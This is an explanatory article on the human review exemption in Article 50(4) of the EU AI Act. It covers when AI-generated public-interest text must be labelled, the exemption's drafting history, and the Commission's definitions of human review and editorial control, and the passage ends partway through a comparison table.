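# The human review exemption in the EU AI Act's labelling rule for AI-generated text

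## The labelling rule for AI-generated text and its exemption

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four categories of risk. One category covers systems whose main danger is that people do not know they are dealing with AI, and Article 50 sets out the transparency duties for those systems. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption will often determine whether readers see a label on AI-generated text from a newspaper, public agency or listed company.

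### Who must do what under Article 50

The Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper whose journalists draft articles with ChatGPT is a deployer.

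In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026; "the Guidelines"), the European Commission clarifies who counts as a deployer. Having authority over a system means being responsible for the decision to use it and for how it is used, so journalists who follow their employer's instructions are not themselves deployers. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either, nor is a platform that only hosts other people's text. The rule applies to publishers outside the Union if they themselves foresee that their output will circulate in the Union. For individuals, the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, sets the test as regular economic benefit or other professional activity. A freelance writer who posts AI-written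 text for a living is therefore a deployer, while a hobbyist who posts it is outside the Act.

Article 50 gives these two groups the following duties:

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | Obvious cases; some law enforcement systems |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form | Assistive standard editing; no substantial change to the input; law enforcement |
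| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Law enforcement |
| 50(4), first subparagraph | Deployer | Label deepfakes | Law enforcement; lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| 50(4), second subparagraph | Deployer | Label public-interest text | Law enforcement; human review or editorial control, together with editorial responsibility |

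Article 50(2) and Article 50(4) can both apply to the same text. Article 50(2) requires the provider to attach a signal, such as a watermark or metadata, that software can detect but a reader will usually not notice. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to tell readers openly that the text is AI-generated. People must be able to perceive this label without special tools or extra steps, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's watermark. The label must reach readers no later than their first exposure to the text. The Commission's example is a notice at the start of the publication, and a line in the terms of use does not count.

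The human review exemption applies only to Article 50(4). It removes the need for a visible label but does not change the provider's marking duty. An editor-reviewed article may therefore carry no notice to readers but still contain a mark that a detector can find.

### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty applies to text that an AI system has generated or manipulated if the text is published, its purpose is to inform the public, and it concerns a matter of public interest. Article 50(4) does not define any of these terms. The definitions in use come from the European Commission's Guidelines.

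A text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether at once or one after another. Payment makes no difference, so an article behind a paywall counts as published. Professional correspondence, posts on a company's internal network and messages in a small closed chat group do not. The Commission drew this test by analogy from EU Court of Justice judgments on broadcasting and copyright, including *Mediakabel* and *SGAE*.

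A text has the purpose of informing the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. This includes opinion columns as well as news reports, and excludes only short texts that convey nothing material.

Matters of public interest are those relevant to society at large that merit public debate or scrutiny, and they may be as local as a town's affairs. The Commission lists politics, public administration, justice and law enforcement, fundamental rights, public security, public health, the environment and consumer safety. It also includes any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. That last item makes the list open-ended, and the Commission accepts that its content can change over time and with context.

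The worked examples in the Guidelines give a better sense of the reach. Four kinds of text need a label unless the exemption applies:

- an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision
- the AI-manipulated parts of a lifestyle article that compares how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women
- AI-manipulated corporate reports with investor information on a listed company's website
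- an AI-generated storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile

Only the first of these examples comes from a news organisation. In it, a person wrote the article and an AI system wrote the summary, so the labelling duty applies to the summary.

According to the Commission, the labelling rule does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, advertisements and product descriptions, a consultant's AI-manipulated advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The Commission does not say which condition each example fails, but a novel does not set out to inform the public, and the client advice and the chatbot's answer are not published. If a website posted the chatbot's answer for all visitors, the website's operator would need a label or the exemption. The Commission leaves advertising outside the rule only as long as it makes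 no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, so one sentence about blood pressure could bring a food supplement's description under the rule.

### The two conditions of the exemption

A deployer whose text meets all of these criteria can still publish it without a label on two conditions. The text must have undergone either human review or editorial control, and an individual or a legal entity must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher that accepts responsibility for text no one has examined must therefore still label it. According to the Commission, whoever examines the text must engage with its substance, so a spelling check is not enough.

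Neither condition depends on how much of the text the AI wrote. The exemption can therefore cover an article drafted entirely by AI, and it does not automatically cover one with only a single AI-written paragraph.

The labelling duty covers text that AI has generated or manipulated, but the exemption mentions only "AI-generated content". Read literally, the exemption could never apply to a human-written article that an AI system had partly rewritten, however thoroughly an editor checked it. The European Commission reads the exemption as covering both kinds of text and gives an AI-manipulated newspaper article as an example. That is surely the sensible reading, since the literal one would treat text with more human work in it more harshly.

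A separate exception covers uses authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Commission's example is an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat, which the police may post without human review or a label.

The Act has no human review exemption for deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that an AI system has made or altered, that resembles existing people, things, places or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be genuine. Apart from the law enforcement exception, the rule is relaxed only for evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works, and the deployer must still disclose that the deepfake exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a newspaper might illustrate an AI-written report about a minister with a realistic AI-generated picture of the minister at a meeting that never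 took place. An editor's review can exempt the report from labelling, but the picture needs a label even if an editor has approved it.

### How the exemption entered the Act

The exemption's wording is older than the duty it now limits. When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, Article 52, the forerunner of Article 50, required labels for deepfakes in images, audio and video but had no comparable requirement for text. The Japan Times (2023) counted one use of the word "chatbot" in the proposal's 108 pages.

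The earliest known form of the exemption is in an amendment proposed in the European Parliament that concerned high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest obligations, rather than labelling. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, and colleagues proposed adding certain text generators to the high-risk list. These were systems that write complex texts, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers, from limited human input, where the result would falsely appear to be human-written and authentic. Aleksandr Tiulkanov's *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* reproduces the amendment, number 3237. It exempted systems used exclusively for content that undergoes human review and for whose publication someone established in the Union "is liable or holds editorial responsibility". A parallel amendment by the other lead member, Brando Benifei,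 and colleagues instead had an exception for evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. Parltrack, an archive of parliamentary documents, dates the committee amendments to 13 June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The idea came back in February 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache circulated a compromise list of high-risk systems. PYMNTS, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the list included AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing. According to Euractiv's own report, which Tiulkanov quotes, text was exempt if it had human review and a person or organisation was legally liable for it. Critics objected that the plan would make ChatGPT as a whole a high-risk system. Tiulkanov disagreed because ChatGPT shows its output to the person who typed the prompt, and that person decides whether to use it. On his reading, almost any ordinary use of a chatbot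 includes human review. The Commission's 2026 standard is much stricter, but the exchange shows how broadly "human review" can be read when it is not defined.

In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament kept text within the deepfake rule and widened the definition of a deepfake to include text that depicted people, without their consent, as saying or doing things they had not. Under that version, a fabricated interview might have needed a label, but an ordinary AI-written news report would not have. Parliament's article had no exception for human review. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had left text out of the deepfake rule in its position of December 2022.

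The present duty emerged in the negotiations between Parliament and the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a correction that the Council's rotating Presidency issued on 1 December 2023, sets the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement side by side. Only the draft agreement has a stand-alone duty to label text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the exemption appears only there.

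The text duty and its exemption entered the Council's papers between 24 and 28 November 2023, after a month in which negotiators had held six technical meetings. In a Council of the European Union note of 24 November, the Presidency left Article 52 for a later document, and in a Council note of 28 November it referred to that document as already issued. The Presidency marked the relevant rows green, which it had explained in a September Council note meant provisional agreement with Parliament at technical level. The labelling of text was not among the twelve topics it reserved for political bargaining in the final round. Officials appear to have settled the exemption before the politicians met.

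The correction of 1 December made one change to the exemption, removing liability as an alternative to editorial responsibility. The previous version had required that someone "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for the publication, the same phrase as in amendment 3237. The repeated phrase is good evidence that the negotiators took their wording from that amendment, though they added editorial control as an alternative to human review and removed the requirement of a person established in the Union. The 2022 amendment would have exempted a system from high-risk obligations, while the final Act exempts a particular text from labelling.

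In the note of 28 November, the Presidency still proposed marking as a duty for the makers of general-purpose AI models. Negotiators reached political agreement in the last round of talks, from 6 to 8 December 2023. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy of the consolidated text of 21 January 2024 circulated by an Austrian law firm, places the duty on the providers of AI systems, in the same article as the labelling rules. It also contains the exemption in substantially its present form. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024.

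None of these papers explains why the legislators wanted the exemption. The note for the preamble in the correction of 1 December concerns the handling of complaints about illegal content. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January, the Presidency explained fourteen main elements of the compromise to the member states, but the labelling of text was not among them. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, calls a "similar disclosure obligation" for text appropriate and then restates the exemption without giving a reason.

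The drafting history offers two clues to the exemption's purpose. First, the 2022 amendment was aimed at text that passes for human work with no accountable person behind it, and on that view a reviewer and a responsible publisher remove the problem. The second clue is the exemption's place in the article. The 2021 proposal had lifted the deepfake label where this was necessary for freedom of expression or for the freedom of the arts and sciences, and in the December 2023 table the human review clause appears where that exception had been. This suggests that the negotiators had the press in mind, although the clause is open to any deployer. Both explanations are inferences from the drafting, and a court looking for the legislators' purpose would find little other evidence.

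### Which documents bind

Because that record is thin, later interpretation matters more, and the documents that interpret Article 50 differ in legal force. The Act is binding and applies directly in every member state. The Commission issued the Guidelines under Article 96 as practical help for authorities, providers and deployers, and they are not binding. It published a draft in May 2026, with comments due by 3 June according to The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026*. It released the final version on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The Commission calls the Guidelines a first interpretation and reserves the right to amend or withdraw them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

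Much of the detail publishers work with is therefore provisional. For example, the Commission expects every human review to include fact-checking, and it wants the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find. Neither expectation appears in Article 50(4). Authorities will probably follow the Guidelines, but a court could require less or more than they do.

According to one sentence on the Commission's question-and-answer page, text that has undergone human review or editorial control needs no label. That sentence omits the other half of the test, editorial responsibility, which the page defines later, so a deployer can't rely on it alone.

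The third document is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code), which the Commission published in final form on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary. Article 50(7) provides for such codes, and a forerunner of that provision entered the draft through the same correction of 1 December 2023 that removed liability from the exemption. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both assessed the Code as adequate, so authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to its measures. Deployers who have not signed must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It specifically mentions the Code as a way to demonstrate human review or editorial control, especially for deployers outside the media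 who have no established editorial standards. Signing does not itself exempt any text, since the Act's conditions are the same for everyone.

### When the rule applies

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer need not label text that it published before that date. The European Commission considers that text published on or after that date needs a label even if an AI system wrote it earlier, unless the exemption applies. For example, a sustainability report that a company generated in July and posted in September falls under the rule.

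The Commission treats deepfakes differently. Under the Guidelines, those generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, regardless of when they were published. The question-and-answer page obscures this difference by stating generally that content generated before that date needs no retroactive label. The Guidelines are more specific, and a publisher with unpublished AI drafts would be unwise to rely on the question-and-answer page instead.

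In 2026 the EU also amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, a regulation that postponed several deadlines. Within Article 50, it gave extra time only for machine-readable marking, and only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed giving them until 2 February 2027, and members of Parliament preferred 2 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The legislators settled on 2 December 2026. Deployers got no extra time for visible labels, so for four months they had to label public-interest text or meet the conditions of the exemption even when the tools that wrote it did not yet have to mark their output.

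## How much AI involvement brings a text under the rule

A publisher needs the exemption only if an AI system has "generated or manipulated" the text. The Act uses these words for both the provider's marking duty and the deployer's labelling duty, but it does not define either word or set a share of AI-written words above which a text needs a label. Much professional writing now combines human and AI work. For example, a person may draft a text, have a chatbot tighten it and then correct it with a grammar tool. Whether the rule covers such a text depends on what the software did to it.

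### Generation, manipulation and mixed content

The European Commission defines "generation" and "manipulation" in the part of the Guidelines on providers. Generation means producing synthetic material, for example from a person's prompt. Manipulation means altering existing content, whether a person or a machine made it. If a press officer asks a chatbot for a statement on a chemical spill, the chatbot generates text. If she pastes in her own statement and asks for a more reassuring tone, it manipulates text.

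The Commission applies the rule to content that mixes AI output with human-created material, not only to content generated entirely by AI, so an AI-written report with a human-written introduction is still covered.

In the Commission's view, software does not generate content if it only selects, ranks or arranges existing material, or if it extracts and structures data for internal analysis without summarising it. A news site can therefore let an AI system choose which articles to list on its front page without coming under the rule. If the system also writes a one-sentence summary beneath each link, those summaries are AI-generated text.

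An AI system can also heavily influence an article without writing any of it. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot for an outline, a list of questions and background on a dispute, then writes every sentence herself. The duty in Article 50(4) concerns text that an AI system has generated or manipulated, so it does not cover her article. But if she copies a paragraph of the chatbot's background into the article, that paragraph comes under the rule.

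### Where editing ends and rewriting begins

Article 50(2) has two exceptions for light changes. Providers do not have to mark the output of systems that perform an assistive function for standard editing, or of systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

The European Commission defines standard editing as small changes to grammar, readability, quality or format that prepare existing content for publication without creating new content. An edit no longer counts as standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. The Commission uses the same three criteria to decide whether an alteration is substantial, so the exceptions for standard editing and for insubstantial alterations are nearly the same test in practice. The Act's wording describes kinds of system, but the Commission applies the exceptions to each output. A chatbot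 must therefore mark an essay it writes, but not one it corrects.

The Commission's examples place common uses of AI on either side of the line:

| What the AI system does | Must the provider mark the output? |
|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No |
| Polishes wording without changing substance, meaning, style or messaging | No |
| Changes the format | No |
| Transcribes a conversation | No |
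| Translates a text | No |
| Paraphrases or rewrites, changing style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Summarises a text | Yes |

Summaries probably count because whoever summarises a text decides what to leave out, even if every remaining statement is accurate.

Style is the hardest of the three factors to apply. Under the general test, a change to meaning, style *or* intent is enough, but the Commission's example of paraphrasing describes a change to style, structure *and* meaning. If a ministry asks a chatbot to turn a dense notice about flood insurance into plain language, a good result has a completely different style but the same meaning, so it meets the general test without matching the example. The general test should take priority over an illustration of it, so the provider would have to mark the plain-language version. But the Commission also exempts "minor stylistic polishing",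 and it leaves the boundary between polishing and a change of style to be assessed case by case.

### Whether these exceptions also protect deployers

The two exceptions are for providers, and Article 50(4), which covers deployers, does not repeat them. Read strictly, the Act could require a deployer to label a human-written article because its author ran it through a spellchecker, even though the spellchecker's provider would not have to mark the result.

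The structure of Article 50 supports the strict reading. The legislators repeated the law enforcement exception in all four transparency duties, so they knew how to carry an exception from one duty to another, but they carried no other exception over to the text rule. In the Guidelines, the Commission names only two exceptions to that rule, the law enforcement exception and the human review exemption.

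The treatment of very short texts supports the same conclusion. The Commission exempts single words and image captions from the provider's marking duty. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, also exempts providers from watermarking text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, because watermarks in such short passages are unreliable. It has no such exemption for deployers, and those who sign it must label even single words and brief phrases, although they may put the notice beside the text or at the start of a session if a label would make the text hard to read.

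An AI-written headline above a human-written news story probably needs a label unless the human review exemption applies, because the Commission excludes only short texts that convey nothing material, and most headlines state a fact. A 60-word storm warning on social media could also need a visible label, even if it carries no watermark.

The argument for leniency depends on the word "manipulates", which appears in both Article 50(2) and Article 50(4). The Commission explains that content comes under Article 50(2) once an AI system has manipulated it beyond standard editing. If the word means the same in Article 50(4), light editing never triggers the labelling duty and deployers do not need an exception for it. However, the Commission limits its explanation to Article 50(2).

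A better clue is the European Commission's statement that any "substantive" AI intervention after an editor has approved a text voids the exemption, which implies that a trivial one does not. If an AI system can correct a comma after approval without voiding the exemption, the same correction before approval probably should not trigger the rule. The purpose of Article 50 also supports a lenient reading. The Commission describes that purpose as reducing deception, misinformation and manipulation, and spellchecking an article does not mislead readers about who wrote it.

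For deepfakes, the Commission disregards minor changes such as adjusted lighting or reduced noise. It can do this because content is a deepfake only if it could falsely pass as authentic, and small corrections rarely affect that. The text rule has no such condition, so deployers of text cannot use the same argument.

A cross-reference in the Guidelines adds to the confusion. For the meaning of "generating" or "manipulating" text under Article 50(4), the Commission refers readers to its section on how providers mark their output. That section defines neither word, so the Commission presumably meant to cite the section containing the definitions. The Commission does not refer readers to the section on the exceptions.

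The most defensible reading is that the provider's exceptions do not apply to deployers, but that "manipulates" does not cover minor changes. Correcting a comma is not manipulation in any ordinary sense, so spellchecking and light polishing fall outside Article 50(4). Using AI to replace a text's wording falls under it, even if the meaning stays the same. A court could disagree, so a deployer who has used AI for more than correction would be safer labelling the text or meeting the conditions of the exemption.

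### Translation as a test case

The European Commission's examples imply that a publisher may have to label an AI translation under Article 50(4), even though Article 50(2) does not require the provider to mark it. Translation replaces all the words of a text but preserves its meaning, and the Commission lists "AI-generated translations of text" among the minor alterations that providers need not mark. However, its examples of text that qualifies for the human review exemption include an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, which a person has reviewed. The publisher would need that exemption only if Article 50(4) otherwise required it to label the translation.

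The translation would probably need a label without review, because the other examples in the same list, such as an AI-generated safety warning and an AI-generated sustainability report, all would. A distinction between "AI-supported" and "AI-generated" translation does not easily explain the example either. If "AI-supported" means that a human translator did more of the work, it would be strange for the publisher to face a stricter rule as a result.

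The two statements are compatible if a translation counts as AI-generated or AI-manipulated text under both paragraphs. Article 50(2) then excuses the provider because the translation does not substantially alter the meaning. Article 50(4) has no such exception, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's and must label the translation or meet the conditions of the human review exemption.

The rule can cover AI translations of text written by people, so it greatly affects organisations that publish in several languages. Suppose a regional health authority's staff write vaccination advice in German, and the authority uses an AI system to translate it into Turkish, Arabic and Ukrainian for its website. The German text needs no label, but the translations do unless they meet the conditions of the exemption. If a reader's browser translates the German page instead, the authority has nothing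 to label, because it has not used an AI system and only that reader sees the result.

There is a reasonable case for this outcome, because a mistranslated dose or age limit can do real harm and readers who need the translation usually cannot check it against the original. But a bare "AI" label may lead them to think a machine wrote the medical advice, when it only translated what the authority's staff had written.

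### Fact-checking systems

Automated fact-checking is a more complicated case because the AI system both analyses existing material and writes about it. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, examined whether the provider's exceptions could cover such systems. Their typical system finds claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, judges whether each claim is true and then uses a large language model to write an explanation based on the retrieved sources. They conclude that neither exception applies. The system assigns the claim a truth value, a confidence score and a justification, which changes the substance rather than helping with presentation.

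The paper came out before the Guidelines, but the Commission's definitions lead to the same result more directly, because the explanation is new content and standard editing never creates new content. The definitions also suggest a distinction that Schmitt and colleagues do not draw, between writing the explanation and finding claims or retrieving articles. Those search tasks resemble selecting and ranking existing content, which generates nothing. A journalist who uses the system only to find sources and writes the verdict herself would not be publishing AI-generated text.

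Schmitt and colleagues also argue that the editing required for human oversight removes the evidence of origin that machine-readable marking is supposed to preserve. Once a journalist has reviewed, revised and published the system's verdict, they say, nobody can cleanly separate the human text from the AI text. A watermark is unlikely to survive the revision, and existing metadata formats cannot record how several sources, each with its own confidence weighting, contributed to the verdict.

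The paper bases this argument on the design of such systems and on earlier research on watermarks, and reports no test on newsroom copy. It also assumes that Article 50(2) requires providers to add a label for human readers. The Commission requires only a machine-readable marking and a detection tool whose results people can understand, so some of the difficulties the paper describes are less serious than they seem. Its point about editing is still persuasive where journalists rewrite heavily.

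The blurred boundary matters less for the deployer, because mixed text comes under the rule. A publisher does not have to work out whether a person or a machine wrote each sentence to know that the text needs a label or the exemption. That matters only if the publisher wants to label just part of the text, which the Code permits where appropriate. Partial labelling works well for an AI summary above a human-written article, but it is of little use for a verdict that a journalist and an AI system have rewritten sentence by sentence.

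### The Code's abandoned categories and its icons

The Code's drafters originally wanted publishers to tell readers how much of a text was AI work. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) divided content that needed a label into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content, such as an article written from a prompt, was the autonomous work of an AI system, without authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" content combined human and AI work, and a text fell into this category if the AI system "substantially impacts" its content.

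The drafters gave several examples of AI-assisted text:

- human-written text with AI-written passages added
- human-written text that an AI system has rewritten or summarised
- AI-generated text that imitates a particular person's style
- text in which an AI system has altered the description of events, people, arguments or interpretations

A common icon would have shown readers which category applied. One sample design used two colours for the letters "AI" to distinguish the categories.

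The "substantially impacts" test would have given deployers an explicit lower limit, which Article 50(4) lacks. A human-written article in which AI only corrected the spelling would have fallen into neither category. But the drafters did not define "substantially", and the upper limit was also unclear. If a scientist gave a chatbot three pages of her own findings and asked it to write an article from them, the chatbot would write every sentence, but the substance would be hers. The draft did not specify whether such notes counted as human-authored content or merely as a prompt.

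The categories could also have made the exemption seem too narrow. In one passage, the drafters described it as a way to "avoid disclosure of AI-assisted text publications", which suggests that fully AI-generated text could not qualify. They almost certainly did not mean this, because the same sentence required proof that "AI-generated or manipulated" text had undergone review.

The second draft, published on 5 March 2026, no longer contained that phrase or the two categories. The European Commission wrote in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) that the taxonomy had been "completely removed". In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in general terms that they had made anything that went beyond the Act voluntary and had left the scope of definitions and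 exceptions to the Guidelines. Either reason could justify removing the taxonomy. It went beyond Article 50(4), which requires a publisher to disclose that text is "artificially generated or manipulated" but not to specify which, and its "substantially impacts" test in effect defined the rule's scope.

The law firm Cooley welcomed the change in *EU AI Act* (2026), writing that the categories would have been a "significant ongoing classification burden" and that removing them made compliance simpler. The newsletter aicentral objected in *What Counts as AI-Generated?* that it was still unclear at what point content becomes AI-generated and must be disclosed. The Guidelines partly answered this four months later by defining generation and manipulation. They still set no express lower limit for text under Article 50(4), so aicentral's objection still partly holds.

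The final Code brought the distinction back as an option. Signatories who label a text must show the letters "AI", normally in English, and Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to add whether the system generated or manipulated the text. The Commission's AI Office designed three icons that anyone may use for free. The "AI generated" icon is for fully AI-generated content, the "AI modified" icon is for partly modified content, and the third icon shows only "AI".

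The drafters based the wording on user tests in several member states. Participants noticed all the designs easily, but designs with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The Code includes no figures from the tests, but the findings and methodology are due to be published. The tests measured how people perceive the icons, not whether publishers will choose the right one.

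It can be difficult to choose an icon. An unreviewed machine translation, for example, fits neither worded icon well, because an AI system produced every sentence but a person wrote the original article. Deployers may add their own wording to the plain icon, so the health authority in the earlier example could put "AI" and "translated from German" above its Turkish page.

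## What counts as human review or editorial control

The exemption requires "a process of human review or editorial control", but the Act does not define either term. The European Commission defines both in points 133 to 137 of the Guidelines, where it also lists checks that do not qualify and explains what happens when an AI system changes a text after an editor has approved it.

### Human review

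The European Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about its subject. Its two examples are academic peer review and professional validation chains. It does not explain the second term, which presumably means that several specialists approve a document in turn, as when an engineer and then a lawyer clear a recall notice for a faulty car part.

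"Deliberate" means that the person set out to examine the text, so a page designer who happens to notice a wrong date while fitting an article around a photograph has not reviewed it. "Substance" means the text's content, so checking only its tone, length or house style is not review in this sense.

The reviewer's knowledge must relate to the subject of the text. The Commission seems to consider working knowledge enough, because it accepts that compliance staff can review a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report. A compliance officer knows the reporting rules but may be unable to tell whether a factory's emissions figure is right. She can ask the factory's engineers for the measurements. The definition also allows several reviewers, so an engineer could check the emissions chapter instead.

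"Professional judgement" is harder to define, but it more plausibly describes a standard of care than a job title, because the Commission opens the exemption to any deployer that takes editorial responsibility. On that reading, a residents' association could have its AI-written newsletter about a planning dispute reviewed by a well-informed volunteer, such as someone who has followed the dispute for ten years.

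Every human review must include fact-checking. The Commission does not specify whether the reviewer must check every statement or only the important ones, or which sources she must consult. When an AI system summarises an article the newsroom has already checked, comparing the summary with the article should normally be enough, since the most likely errors are those the AI system introduced. If an AI system wrote a report from a prompt, there is no checked original, so the reviewer has to consult documents, data or people. In an opinion column, she can check the facts behind the argument, though not the opinion itself.

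Reviewers need to check a translation against the original. Checking the health authority's Turkish vaccination page takes someone who reads both languages and knows enough medicine to notice a changed dose or age limit. A translator and a nurse could do it together.

Under the definition, the person who generates a text can also review it. For example, a freelance journalist who prompts a chatbot for an article on hospital waiting times can review the result herself, provided she knows the subject and checks the facts. Peer review involves other people, but the Commission offers it only as an example. Requiring a second reviewer would exclude one-person publications from the exemption, although the Commission accepts that an individual can hold editorial responsibility.

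The review must come before publication. Article 50(4) refers to text that "has undergone" the process, and a text that needs a label must carry it by the time a reader is first exposed to it. The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, therefore requires signatories outside the media to have policies for review or control "prior to publication". If a website posts an AI-written article at 6 a.m. and an editor reviews it at 9 a.m., the article needs a label for those three hours. The editor can probably remove the label afterwards, because the Commission applies the duty each time a new reader is exposed to the text, and by then the text has undergone review.

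### Editorial control and the word "or"

The European Commission defines editorial control as control that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, exercises in practice. The entity must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of a text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of the facts and the trustworthiness of the sources.

A communications manager who can comment on a text but must publish whatever head office sends does not have this authority, nor does an editor who can hold an article back only for lack of space. The words "in practice" mean that a power that exists only on an organisation chart is not enough. An editor whose publishing software posts articles before she sees them has not exercised her power. She does exercise it when she approves a text unchanged, as long as she has considered its substance.

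Article 50(4) refers to "human review or editorial control", so a publisher needs only one of the two. Before the Guidelines came out, they seemed to differ in depth. In *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, the law firm Taylor Wessing interpreted human review as a limited compliance check, in which someone compares the text with factual or legal benchmarks and approves or rejects it, and editorial control as a more substantive engagement with the content. On that reading, any publisher willing to accept editorial responsibility could have chosen the lighter check.

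The Commission's definitions remove most of that difference. Both routes now require someone to engage with the substance of the text, and they differ mainly in who does this. A reviewer must know the subject but needs no power over publication. An editorial entity needs that power, but the Commission does not expressly require it to know the subject. A hospital can therefore ask a cardiologist who has no say over publication to review an AI-written web page on heart failure. A newspaper's night editor without medical training can exercise control over an article on the same topic, provided she questions its claims and sources.

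The first route has a gap because the reviewer needs no power over publication. Suppose the cardiologist points out a wrong dose and the hospital publishes the page anyway. Read literally, the exemption would still cover the page, because it has undergone human review, even though the reviewer rejected it. The legislators can hardly have intended that, and an authority would have good grounds to treat such a review as a formality. However, the Commission does not expressly require publishers to act on what a reviewer finds.

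The Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) applies its labelling measures to text that lacks review or control *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility, where the "and" should be "or". Read literally, this wording would let a publisher avoid those measures by accepting responsibility for text that no one had read. The Act requires a label for such text, and it prevails over the Code.

### Checks that do not count

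The European Commission lists several kinds of check that satisfy neither route:

- superficial, purely formal or procedural checks, such as correcting spelling or grammar
- an editorial policy on its own
- automated review
- cursory approval, in which the reviewer or editor does not engage with the substance

A review policy is not enough, because the exemption depends on what staff did with a particular text. If a newspaper requires two people to check every AI-written article, an article that neither of them checked still needs a label.

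Automated review does not qualify because the Act requires *human* review, even though a second AI system that compares each claim with its source might catch errors that a tired editor would miss. Excluding automated review matters more for editorial control, because the Act does not put the word "human" before that term. Without the exclusion, a publisher could argue that an editor controls each text by setting the criteria that software uses to release it.

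Staff can still use such software as an aid. If it flags a doubtful figure and a reporter looks it up, she has checked that figure. But if she looks only at what the software flags, no person has examined the rest of the text.

A review is cursory if the reviewer does not consider what the text says. The Commission sets no minimum review time or number of corrections, so approving a text quickly or without changes does not by itself make the review cursory.

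On its question-and-answer page, the European Commission repeats both definitions and says that superficial, formal and procedural checks do not count. It omits the requirement that human review include at least fact-checking, the exclusion of automated review, and the rule on later AI changes. A publisher that relied only on that page to design its workflow could miss all three.

### AI changes after sign-off

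If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after editorial sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated. Any substantive AI intervention at that stage voids the exemption. Otherwise, a publisher could have a person check a draft and then publish an AI rewrite without a label.

This rule can apply to routine steps late in production. An AI tool might shorten an approved article for a phone alert, write a new headline for search engines or produce a simpler version for younger readers. Each result is a new text that the editor has not seen.

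Correcting a comma does not void the exemption, because only substantive changes do. Rewording is harder to judge, since replacing one word can change the substance. For example, an AI system that changes "the auditor questioned the payments" to "the auditor condemned the payments" makes the claim much more serious. A publisher cannot know whether rewording has changed the substance unless someone reads it, so the safe course is to review the new version.

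If text altered by an AI system counts as AI-generated, a person can review it like any other AI-generated text, and the exemption should then apply again. This helps editors who ask a chatbot to correct errors they have found in a draft. The editor decided what to correct, but the chatbot may also have changed other sentences, so she needs to read the corrected version before publishing it. If she types the corrections herself, the rule does not apply, because it covers only changes made by AI systems.

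If an AI system adds a self-contained paragraph to an approved article, the publisher could label just that paragraph, unless it changes how readers will understand the rest of the article.

### What changed between the May draft and the July text

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* of May 2026 already had the two routes and most of the wording that defines them. The final text of July is stricter in three respects and slightly looser in one:

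| Subject | May draft | July text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Part of editorial control only | Also a minimum for human review | A review that ignores accuracy no longer qualifies |
| Automated review | No general exclusion | Does not qualify | Software cannot take the place of a reviewer or editor |
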